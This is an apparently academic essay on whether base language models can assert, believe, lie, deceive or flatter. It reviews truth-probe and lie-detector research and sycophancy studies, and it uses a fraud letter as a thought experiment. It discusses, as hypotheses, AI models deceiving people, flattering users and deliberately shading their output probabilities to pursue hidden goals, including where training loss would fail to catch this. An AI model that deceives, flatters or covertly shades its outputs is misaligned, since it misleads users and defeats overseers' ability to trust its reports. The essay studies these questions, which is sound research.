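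Schlangen argues that assertion requires commitment, that commitment requires a person, and that language models aren't persons. A person has one body, maintains herself and can't be restored after death, whereas a chatbot depends on others to maintain it, and its owners can restore it from a backup. It is also unclear whether "the chatbot" means the model or one running copy of it. A person therefore has reasons to look after herself that a chatbot lacks, and these reasons make her open to sanction.

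This is close to Butlin and Viebahn's view, but the argument doesn't seem to need personhood. If the program that pays for its own computers has something to lose, people can sanction it without deciding whether it is a person. Backups matter more, because if the owners could restore the program with its money and good ratings after every scandal, losing credibility would have little effect on it.

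Schlangen is also sceptical about several remedies. Users can stop using a model that gives bad answers, and developers can retrain it, but this provides accountability only in aggregate. The climber who got the wrong answer still cannot hold the model to account for it. Raising accuracy above 95 per cent would help with trivia, but he doubts that most knowledge is like trivia. He also doubts that having a chatbot name a source for every claim would help, because its statement about the source is as unreliable as the claim.

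Sources are more useful than that last objection implies. If the chatbot attributes "about 70°C" to an expedition report, the climber can check whether the report gives that figure. If it does, she can rely on the people who measured and asserted it rather than on the chatbot.

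## Does a base model represent truth apart from what it writes?

A man who tells his insurer that he locked his car is insincere if he remembers leaving it unlocked, and only mistaken if he has forgotten. He says the same thing in both cases, but it contradicts what he believes only in the first.

When a base model continues the quiz of common mistakes by answering that aircraft trails are "smoke", the answer is false. It contradicts something the network holds true only if the network also represents, somewhere inside it, that the trails are ice. Without that representation, the model can't be insincere, and it can't meet Bernard Williams's condition that a speaker decides whether her words will match her beliefs. Even with the representation, whether writing "smoke" would be dishonest is a further question. The next-token probabilities can't establish whether the representation exists,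 because they depend on what the document is likely to say, whether or not it is true. Researchers have therefore looked at the calculations that produce those probabilities.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its representing truth, because a system's goal doesn't tell us how the system achieves it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people still track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

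### Probes and interventions

A network passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of numbers long. These numbers are the network's activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a network's activations. To train one for truth, researchers collect statements that are plainly true or false, run each through the network, and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. They fit the probe to predict from these activations alone whether each statement is true, and test it on statements it hasn't seen, ideally about another subject.

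One of the simplest methods subtracts one average from another:

t = (average activations for true statements) − (average activations for false statements)

Suppose each statement had only two activations, a and b. If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2), then t is (2, −1), and a statement's score along this direction is 2a − b. The average true statement scores 5 and the average false one scores 0. A new statement with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so the probe classifies it as true.

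A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the network uses that information. An accountant could estimate from a restaurant's water bills how many guests it had, though nobody at the restaurant uses the bills for that. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers add the direction t to the activations, or subtract it, while the network is processing a statement. If the output changes, the direction affects what the network writes.

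### The first truth probes

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false, using two base models, OPT 6.7B and Llama 2 7B. The probes were accurate on sentences similar to their training sentences, which included statements like "Penguins can fly" but not negations like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't fix this, so the probes weren't detecting whether a sentence was true.

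A method from 2022 uses no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took each question, answered it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and looked for a direction in the activations that treats the two answers as opposites. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, these should add up to 1, so the method penalises

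(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

A probe could avoid this penalty by outputting 0.5 every time, so a second penalty discourages outputs near 0.5. The models included GPT-J, which is a base model, and others that had also been trained on particular tasks.

Other properties behave in nearly the same way under negation, such as being believed by most Westerners. The method also starts by removing the most obvious difference within each pair, which is that one text contains "Yes" and the other "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the next most obvious difference is the model's knowledge. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes, too, failed when negation changed the wording.

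Also in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark gave base versions of Llama 2 true and false statements about such things as the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, along with negated versions. They found directions in the models' activations that separated the true statements from the false ones. When they asked a model whether a statement was true, shifting its activations along the direction could make it treat a false statement as true or a true one as false. However, the direction for sentences of the form "X is in Y" seemed to differ from the one for "X is not in Y".

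### Before and after post-training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of the same models. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a probe on five of six sets of statements and tested it on the sixth, rotating which set was left out. They also tested the base model's probe on the activations of the post-trained version, Instruct. The table gives the percentage accuracy for four of the six sets.

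| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe works about as well on Instruct as Instruct's own probe, and the same is true of interventions. Du and colleagues measured an intervention's effect by how far it moved the difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) towards its limit. For example, if the difference for false statements averages −0.6 and the intervention raises it to 0.6, it has covered 1.2 of the possible 1.6, an effect of 0.75. In the base model, the effects ranged from 0.61 to 0.83. In Instruct, the effects of using the base model's direction and Instruct's own differed by at most 0.04 on every set.

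Du and colleagues also looked for a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, and found less similarity between the two models. Adding Instruct's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent of them. So post-training seems to change refusal considerably but leave the truth direction mostly as pretraining made it. If the truth direction is a representation of truth, base models already represent truth before post-training.

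The direction Du and colleagues found might represent which word comes next rather than whether the statement is true. Before each statement, the prompt contained four others, each followed by TRUE or FALSE. They took the direction from the last token of the prompt, where the network is about to produce one of those words. In a document like this, TRUE follows exactly the true statements, so a probe for the next word would do as well as a probe for truth. If the direction does represent the next word, we would also expect shifting the activations to change the answer.

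### What would make a representation a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we'd expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for a sentence, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for cities, numbers and any other subject.
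- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

The directions in base models do fairly well on accuracy, at least for simple facts. Coherence has improved since researchers began including negated sentences. Du and colleagues' tests across subjects are evidence for uniformity, but Marks and Tegmark's results for negation are evidence against it.

Use is the hardest to establish. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a model recommends the umbrella, but recommends the newspaper after researchers shift its representation of "Umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity, it was relying on that representation. But this assumes that the model is trying to help. A model trying to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs, and it would write something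 quite different. We can't tell whether a model is using a belief properly without knowing what it uses the belief for, and in a base model that varies with the document.

An accurate probe can also seem to track truth when it tracks something that usually accompanies it. Researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, and the true ones tend to be easy to check online, accepted by scientists, and believed by most people in the West. Two other properties deserve particular attention in a base model because both help predict text: whether people commonly say the sentence, and whether the document presents it as true.

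### Right answers in the middle of the network

If a base model represents the truth apart from what it writes, we might be able to find cases where it represents a right answer but writes a wrong one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for such cases in eight base models and three models trained to follow instructions. The models classified short texts, for instance by topic or by whether the writer was pleased.

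Each prompt began with up to 40 labeled examples. The labels were correct in one condition and consistently wrong in another, where every text of one kind got the label of another kind. The researchers then applied the network's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. This gives the answer the network would have produced if it had stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, this method needs no new training, and it reads the activations with a step the network already uses.

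In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. After a certain layer the results diverged, and accuracy with wrong examples fell from there on. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. The table gives average accuracy over 14 datasets, in per cent, for the full network and for the network with its late layers switched off.

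| Base model | Wrong examples, full network | Wrong examples, late layers off | Right examples, full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 |

The gain for GPT-J is large, but the gain for GPT-NeoX is smaller than its margin of error. Even GPT-J, with its late layers turned off, was still far less accurate than when it was given correct examples. So the middle layers give the right label more often than the output does, but not reliably.

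Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads, components that copy information from earlier in the text. If the examples label a tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and the next item is a beet, some heads in the later layers attend to the labels of the other vegetables and make "sport" more probable. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J, about 1 per cent of the total, closed an average of 38.9 per cent of the gap between right and wrong examples, while switching off five random heads had little effect.

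Halawi and colleagues had conjectured that the model knows the right answer and says the wrong one. One point in favour is that the model has to group the beet with the vegetables before it can give it the same wrong label. The labels' ordinary meaning also matters, because when the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one task, the middle layers no longer did better than chance.

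But the early layers may just favour the label that usually follows such a text, before later layers adjust for the pattern in this particular document. Revising an early prediction in this way wouldn't amount to suppressing a belief. To count as a belief, the right label would have to affect the rest of the network in some way beyond being overwritten. The tasks also test knowledge such as whether a review is favourable, which is very different from knowledge of factual matters such as aircraft trails.

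### Characters with false beliefs

Another approach is to have a model write as someone who held false beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types from past eras. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth.

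The researchers got models to play the characters by describing them, listing up to 32 biographical facts, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, or using a more thorough procedure called Open Character Training. A truth probe then scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. In a separate test, the researchers put a false claim into the model's own turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and had another model judge whether the first model stood by the claim. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which makes them misbehave on unrelated subjects. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

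| Training | Rise in probe score for the false claims | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.28 | 56% |

(The claims in the last row are different. The rise is for statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities, and the defence rate also covers other kinds of false statement.)

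After ordinary fine-tuning, the model played its characters convincingly, but the probe scores hardly moved. In an exchange from Sturgeon and colleagues' summary, when challenged about the aether, the model replied, still as Darwin, that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The fine-tuned models defended 65 per cent of the true statements that their characters would have accepted, so imitating a modest character doesn't explain why they gave up the false ones so easily.

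These results suggest that a model can write as someone with false beliefs while representing those beliefs as false. But the study tested only post-trained models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, and what it calls the "base model" in some comparisons is the post-trained model before it learned a character. The stable scores might therefore reflect what the default assistant character believes, even while the model writes as Darwin, and a base model has no default character. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than belief.

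von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave good reason to take that warning seriously. They had three post-trained models answer questions both as the assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, which produced 8,916 answers. Many existing probes could tell the true answers from the false ones. But the true answers had all followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones a character's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

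The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same prompt, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They measured how often a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Another probe, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

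In further tests, truth conflicts with properties that usually accompany it. One prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to compare "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they were partly tracking whether an answer followed instructions. The exception did no better overall, because on other tests it scored false answers above true ones.

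von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts plus cases in which the prompt demanded a false answer. It scored 0.98 even when both answers followed the character's prompt. So these models' activations do contain information about which answer is true, whoever is speaking, and a probe can find it if its training separates truth from obedience. Here "true" means both correct and what the assistant says by default. The experiment can't tell those apart, because the researchers kept only questions that the assistant answers correctly.

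### Separating truth from what usually goes with it

A base model has no default answers for researchers to use as a standard, but the same strategy would work. They would need sentences for which truth, common opinion and the document's own view come apart. Napoleon's height provides some:

| Sentence | Document | True? | Presented as true? | Commonly said? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was short | An enemy's pamphlet | No | Yes | Yes |
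| Napoleon was short | A list of popular errors | No | No | Yes |
| Napoleon was of average height | A careful biography | Yes | Yes | No |
| Napoleon was of average height | A crank's list of "lies historians tell" | Yes | No | No |

Suppose researchers train a probe on bare statements of fact and then apply it to many sets of this kind. If the probe tracks truth, the two sentences about average height should score highest. If it tracks what people commonly say, the two about shortness should. If it tracks what the document presents as true, the sentences in the pamphlet and the biography should. The scores could also reflect a mixture of these properties, and their sizes would then show how much each contributes. The researchers would have to separately measure the probability the network assigns to each sentence in its document, since probability might explain the scores too.

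A base model's representation of truth may depend on context. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who found that representations of truth are sensitive to context, and Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that they can change a lot during a conversation. A representation that changed completely with the document would record what the simulated speaker believes.

The probe scores would still not show whether the model uses what the probe detects. To test that, researchers could give a base model two quiz papers containing the statement "Octopuses have three hearts". In the teacher's answer key, the likely next word is "true". In the paper by Tom, who gets every answer wrong, it is "false". The researchers would then shift the model's activations toward falsity at the statement itself, rather than at the point where the model is about to answer.

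If the direction only makes the word "false" more probable, the shift should do that in both the teacher's key and Tom's paper. But if the network computes Tom's wrong answers from the right ones, the shift should make "false" more probable in the key and "true" more probable on Tom's paper. The test should use a model trained on few or no assistant dialogues, so that a positive result doesn't just reflect the assistant's view of octopuses.

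## Can a base model be dishonest?

Suppose a base model took the octopus test, and its wrong answers on Tom's paper turned out to depend on an internal record of the right ones. It would be tempting to call the model a liar. But a short argument leads to the conclusion that no base model is one:

1. Lying requires assertion.
2. Base models assert nothing.
3. Therefore, base models don't lie.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is disputed, mainly because theories that define assertion by its function allow exceptions like "7 × 8 = 56". But these exceptions do little to show that base models lie, because a network that produces "54" in a multiplication table has most likely just made an error.

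The traditional definition of lying requires a statement rather than an assertion, so one could also question premise 1. But the definition also requires an intention to be believed, and pretraining gives us no reason to think that a network has one.

Deception can happen without assertion, and neither premise is about deception. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag so that others will think he is leaving on a trip. A base model that never lies might still deceive people.

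### A con man's letter

A man called Rudd gives a base model the opening of a letter: "Dear Mrs Hallam, I am the solicitor for the estate of your late cousin in Toronto." In the continuation, the cousin has left her $240,000, and the bank will release it once she pays a fee of $900. There was no cousin. Rudd adds his own account number, signs the letter with an invented name and posts it. Mrs Hallam believes the letter and pays the fee.

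Rudd lies to Mrs Hallam and deceives her, because he presents the false sentences as true while knowing they are false. He didn't compose them, but he would be just as guilty if he had copied them from a novel. If a police officer printed the same continuation in a leaflet about fraud, she would not be lying or deceiving anyone.

The simulated speaker is harder to judge. If the prompt had begun with the heading "Exhibit 4: letter used in the inheritance fraud", the apparent author would be a con man, and he would lie within the text as a villain lies in a novel. He wouldn't have deceived anyone yet, because the continuation ends before anyone in it reads the letter. But Rudd's prompt has no such heading, and an honest solicitor with a genuine estate to settle might write the same words. Unless later text shows which of them is writing, there may be no fact about whether the simulated speaker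 is lying, just as a novel can leave open whether a minor character is married.

The network doesn't lie if it doesn't assert. It helped cause Mrs Hallam's false belief, as the printer did, but deceiving her would also require a purpose. The harm the letter did isn't evidence that the network had one.

### Three ways to say something false

According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, a person who says something false may believe it, be trying to deceive, or be making it up without malice or much thought. The paper argues that only the last applies literally to a chatbot built on a base model, because the other two require the chatbot to have its own beliefs or intentions.

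Good faith and deceit can still describe the characters. If a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022 and it answers that France are the champions, it is playing someone honest and well informed by the standards of 2018. The paper's example of a deceitful character is a car dealer, played by a base model that a malicious user has prompted to overcharge people. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the model has to mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage.

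The paper also proposes telling the three cases apart by generating the answer many times. Invented answers will differ widely in meaning, while an error in good faith will stay much the same. A deceitful answer may stay the same too, but it will change with what the questioner seems to know, so an investigator could expose the dealer by posing as each buyer in a separate conversation.

Rudd's letter is a hard case for this test. Across fifty runs the inheritance might be $240,000, $85,000 or $4 million, so the test would class the sum as made up. But the sum would vary just as much if the heading had identified the writer as a con man, because a con man can name any sum he likes. Variation between runs shows how loosely the earlier text constrains the answer, which may have little to do with the character's motives.

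I also doubt that the network literally makes things up. Someone who makes up a story at a dinner party is telling it to the other guests, and is doing something different from a guest who describes her actual holiday. The network performs the same operation whether it outputs "Canberra" or an imaginary legacy. "Making things up" fits the network better than "good faith" or "deceit" only because it requires less of a speaker.

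### Deception without assertion

One could avoid these questions about speech by defining deception through behaviour alone. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use such a definition, which Francis Rhys Ward and others had developed in earlier work. On this definition, S deceives T about a claim p if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
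2. T believes p, and p is false.
3. S doesn't believe p.

The definition doesn't mention words, and it explains belief and intention by what an agent would do in other circumstances. An agent believes p if it acts as though it had observed that p is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that p is false. It intends an outcome if it chose its behaviour to bring that outcome about, meaning that it would be willing to behave differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

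Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees which and decides whether to attack, which is worth doing only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The table shows what a weak S earns.

| Weak S's choice | If T attacks only when S retreats | If T never attacks |
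|---|---|---|
| Defend | 2 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

T's best policy is to attack only when S retreats, so a weak S does better to defend. It defends in order to prevent the attack, since it would retreat if T were never going to attack. T would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak, so S has deceived T, without using words, into believing that S is strong.

On this definition, Rudd deceived Mrs Hallam with the letter, but the network didn't. Her belief is false, and she wouldn't have paid if she had observed that there was no cousin. A network with no beliefs about the cousin doesn't believe that he existed, so it meets the requirement that S doesn't believe p. The remaining requirement is that S intentionally caused her to pay. Rudd did, because he wouldn't have written if the $900 had already been on its way to him. But the network would have computed the same probabilities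 from the same text even if her payment had been certain or impossible.

The network also isn't an agent by the definition Sahbane and colleagues adopt, which is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If we keep the con men's letters the same and change only what happens to people who read the network's text, pretraining produces exactly the same network. If letters like this one had never worked, con men would have written different ones, and training on those would have produced a different network. But the con men would have done that adapting, in response to the effects of their own letters.

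Further training could change this. Suppose Rudd generated thousands of letters, posted them, and adjusted the network to raise the probability of the letters that brought in money. If victims became suspicious of solicitors, the training would move the network towards letters from banks. The whole system would then adapt to its effects on people, and it might well count as deceiving them, whether or not it asserted anything.

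### The charge of bullshit

In 2024 the Glasgow philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater made a different accusation, that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, a term they take from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. For example, a man who talks at length about wine at dinner may only want to seem like a connoisseur. Some of his remarks may be true, but he hasn't checked and doesn't care whether they are.

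Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from soft bullshit, which requires only that the speaker is indifferent to whether the words are true. Accusing chatbots of soft bullshit is safer because Hicks and colleagues are "not confident" that chatbots have intentions at all, a sentence they kept in their *Correction* (2024). In the Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they add that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when what it says is true, because it never tries to represent the world.

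The charge of soft bullshit seems to fit a base model even better than it fits ChatGPT, since nobody has trained a base model to give correct answers. But indifference to truth also requires a speaker. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has beliefs, makes decisions and takes an attitude towards the truth, whereas ChatGPT "doesn't care, because it cannot care". We don't accuse a bathroom scale of bullshitting, though it doesn't care about the truth either.

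Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, goes further and argues that current AI systems "can neither lie nor con", and can't carelessly talk nonsense either, because all of these require at least an internal state, a motivation and a model of another mind. This overstates the case, since networks do have internal states, and probes can read information about truth from some of them. But the reply to the bullshit charge requires only that the network isn't telling anyone anything, because then there is no speaker to be indifferent to the truth. Hicks and colleagues partly concede this in their popular article, where they allow that it may be "a bit of a pretense" to regard ChatGPT as having a conversation with us.

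A person who publishes a base model's text can still be a bullshitter. Suppose the owner of a website publishes thousands of continuations as a medical encyclopedia without reading them. He presents them as the work of someone who tried to get the medicine right, so he misrepresents what he is doing, and the entries that happen to be true don't excuse him. Rehak similarly thinks that people should direct their complaints to the organizations that operate these systems. A person who runs a base model on her own laptop and keeps the text to herself has no such organization to complain to, but nobody has bullshitted her.

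### Do base models flatter the user?

A flatterer, unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, has to fit his words to a particular listener. If base models were sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, that would be some evidence that the network itself has an aim towards its readers. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether base models are sycophantic.

That year, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short user biographies followed by a question. In one, a user named Alice says she researches language technology and that her field is making remarkable progress. She then asks whether the assistant agrees that most recent research on generating text is on the wrong track. The models tended strongly to pick the answer that matched the user's opinion. Larger models did this more, but the amount of reinforcement learning made little difference, and even models with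 none showed the tendency.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found this hard to believe. The prompt contains no information about the assistant's views, so a well-calibrated predictor should have been much less sure that the assistant would agree with Alice. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist repeated the test on OpenAI's models using the questions about language research. The base models sided with the user only slightly more often than not, and larger ones did so no more than smaller ones. Two of OpenAI's later, post-trained models were clearly sycophantic.

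Commenters on the post proposed several explanations for the conflict, but none resolved it. Perez's team had counted how often the flattering answer was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. Using the team's method gave very similar results. Adding the words "I believe the best answer is", which Anthropic's prompt had included, raised one model's score by three points and lowered another's by one. Someone also suggested that Anthropic's "base" models had learned to imitate an assistant, which Perez denied.

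In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran the 2022 test on three models whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Their results fall between the two earlier ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the user, where 50 is neutral.

| Model | Tested by | Base version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | nostalgebraist | 53.7 | – |
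| davinci-002 | nostalgebraist | 53.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | a commenter on the post | 56.7 | – |
| SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | 71.6 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (final version: Tülu 3) | Yang and colleagues | 72.1 | 93.5 |

The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Yang and colleagues also asked about philosophy and politics, had another language model judge the written answers, and left out answers that took no clear side. Even so, all three of their base models tend to agree with the user, and most of the remaining rise comes later.

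In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Counting how often the answer changes can mislead, because the count also depends on how strongly the model favoured its first answer. They therefore measured how much of the model's lead the suggestion removed, where the lead is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the model's own answer and that of the suggested one.

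For example, suppose a suggestion lowers a model's lead by 1. If a base model gave its own answer a probability of 0.40 and the suggested answer 0.30 before the suggestion, its lead was log(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, so it switches. If a post-trained model gave them 0.96 and 0.01, its lead was about 4.6, so it keeps its answer, even though the suggestion lowered both leads by the same amount.

By this measure, every base model moved towards the suggested answer, and a professor's opinion generally moved them more than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly found that the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that carry a stated opinion already do so in the base version, and that their effect more than doubles after post-training.

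The other behaviour is giving way in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the released versions gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely. Results from Yang and colleagues seem to contradict this. On mathematical and medical questions, the base models they tested abandoned 59 to 78 per cent of their correct answers, more than the final versions did. But the challenges in that test included arguments and citations for a wrong answer, so the base models may have been following claims in the text rather than yielding to an unhappy user.

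Much of this deference doesn't look like flattery. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B" shifted models' answers at least half as much as a professor's endorsement of B did, even though it recommends nothing and choosing B would please no one. Agreement with Alice may not be flattery either. Perez and colleagues suggested that the training text contains many conversations between people who share opinions, as on discussion forums, so agreement would often be the likely continuation.

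A fairer test for flattery would put Alice's biography at the start of a formal debate and have the model write her opponent's reply. If the model then disagreed with her, its agreement elsewhere would be a prediction about how those conversations go. The evidence would suggest that the network itself was flattering someone only if it tended to agree with whoever was reading, even when the document made agreement unlikely.

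### Shading a prediction

This suggests that the clearest candidate for dishonesty by the network itself would be giving a token more or less probability than the network's own best estimate in order to bring something about. Writing false sentences wouldn't count, since accurate prediction often requires them.

Suppose a network wants Rudd's fraud to fail. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the letter goes on to ask for a fee, but it outputs 0.1 so that the software will probably draw something harmless. The motive is kind, but the network would be deliberately giving the wrong number to anyone who relied on it to predict letters. If the number isn't an assertion, this isn't a lie, and the case is closer to that of the packed bag.

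Log loss penalizes shading because the expected loss is lowest when the output equals the best estimate. If p is the best estimate and q is the output, and the estimate is accurate, the extra loss is:

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the extra expected loss is about 1.36 nats, so training that included letters of this sort would push the network back towards 0.8. Log loss rewards a network for reporting its own probabilities for the next token, but not for reporting its opinions about Australia or octopuses.

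However, the penalty shrinks much faster than the shading does. If the network output 0.79 instead of 0.8, the extra loss would be only about 0.0003, over 4,000 times smaller than before, although the shading is only 70 times smaller. Many such shifts over a long text could have a cumulative effect while adding little to the loss. There is also no penalty in situations that never come up in training. For example, a network would incur no training loss from shading its predictions only in documents about events after its training ended.

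A third gap would open if predictions could influence the text that they are scored on. Take an extreme case in which people read a forecast and act so that the event happens with exactly the probability announced. A forecaster who announces q then has an expected loss of:

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

This is 0.69 when q is 0.5, 0.33 when q is 0.9, and 0 when q is 0 or 1. She does best by forecasting 0 or 1 and letting people make the forecast come true. Her forecast would be accurate, so it wouldn't be insincere, but she would have chosen it for its effect. In ordinary pretraining, the documents are already written. Even if some contain text from an earlier version of the model, each adjustment improves the model's prediction of that text and doesn't reward the model for having influenced it. The danger would be greater if developers released several versions, let them fill the web with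 text, and kept the one that best predicted the resulting web.

Even where the penalty has a gap, the network would need a goal that shading serves, and nothing in pretraining clearly supplies one. Such a goal might arise as a by-product of learning to predict people who have goals, but I know of no evidence that it has. To show that a network shades its predictions, researchers would have to find a better estimate inside it and show that the output departs from that estimate in the direction that serves the goal. A bad prediction alone would not be enough, because an ordinary error looks the same from outside.

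### Honest, dishonest or neither

Someone could hold that base models are honest by default. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define an honest system as one that believes everything it states:

for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S

They point out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements meets this definition trivially. If a base model is honest only in this sense, its honesty gives nobody a reason to trust its text. If its sentences did count as its statements, then to be honest it would have to believe both that Mrs Hallam had a cousin in Toronto and, as it wrote in the police leaflet, that she didn't. Training has fitted a base model's probabilities to its best estimates of what comes next, so a better version of this verdict is that the model is honest about text. But "accurate" or "well calibrated" describes that virtue without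 suggesting that the network is telling anyone the truth.

Others might say that base models are sometimes dishonest, and their most promising evidence would be a network that represents the right answer but writes the wrong one, as it might when continuing Tom's paper. But an actor playing Tom may also know the right answers, and his lines aren't lies unless he offers them to someone as his own. The same behavior would be stronger evidence of dishonesty in an assistant, if developers have trained it to answer in its own voice.

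It seems right, then, that the base models pretraining normally produces are neither honest nor dishonest. Rehak reaches this verdict by denying that any current AI system could be either. The argument from shading is more modest, since it allows that a network could be dishonest. If researchers found a base model shading its predictions to achieve a goal, the model would be dishonest even though it had never asserted anything.

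### Truthfulness instead of honesty

Mrs Hallam has lost $900 whichever verdict is right. Partly for this kind of reason, Evans and colleagues propose judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, regardless of what the systems believe. They call a system truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. Checking this means comparing its statements with the facts, which is often hard but doesn't require a theory of what a network believes.

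They also worry that a rule requiring only honesty would be easy to get round. If developers reward a system both for making some false statement and for believing what it says, training might teach it to believe the falsehood. Or one part of a large system could sincerely repeat another part's error, like a company spokeswoman whose colleagues have withheld the facts from her.

Since no system can be right about everything, "Truthful AI" proposes a standard that targets "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognized this. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI systems of the time can do, and how high the standards are in that field, but not on why the system produced it. Giving the wrong birthday for a stranger might be negligent if the system could have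 said that it didn't know.

Under the proposal, we don't have to decide whether a base model has beliefs, but we still have to decide which of its sentences are assertions. A rule against stating falsehoods that applied to every sentence would forbid short stories and the quiz of common mistakes. Evans and colleagues don't want every AI system to be truthful, and they give the example of researchers studying untruthful ones. The standard should probably apply to the service that offers the text to people as information. If the mountaineering club runs a base model on its website, we can check its answers about Everest against the facts without asking what the network is doing.

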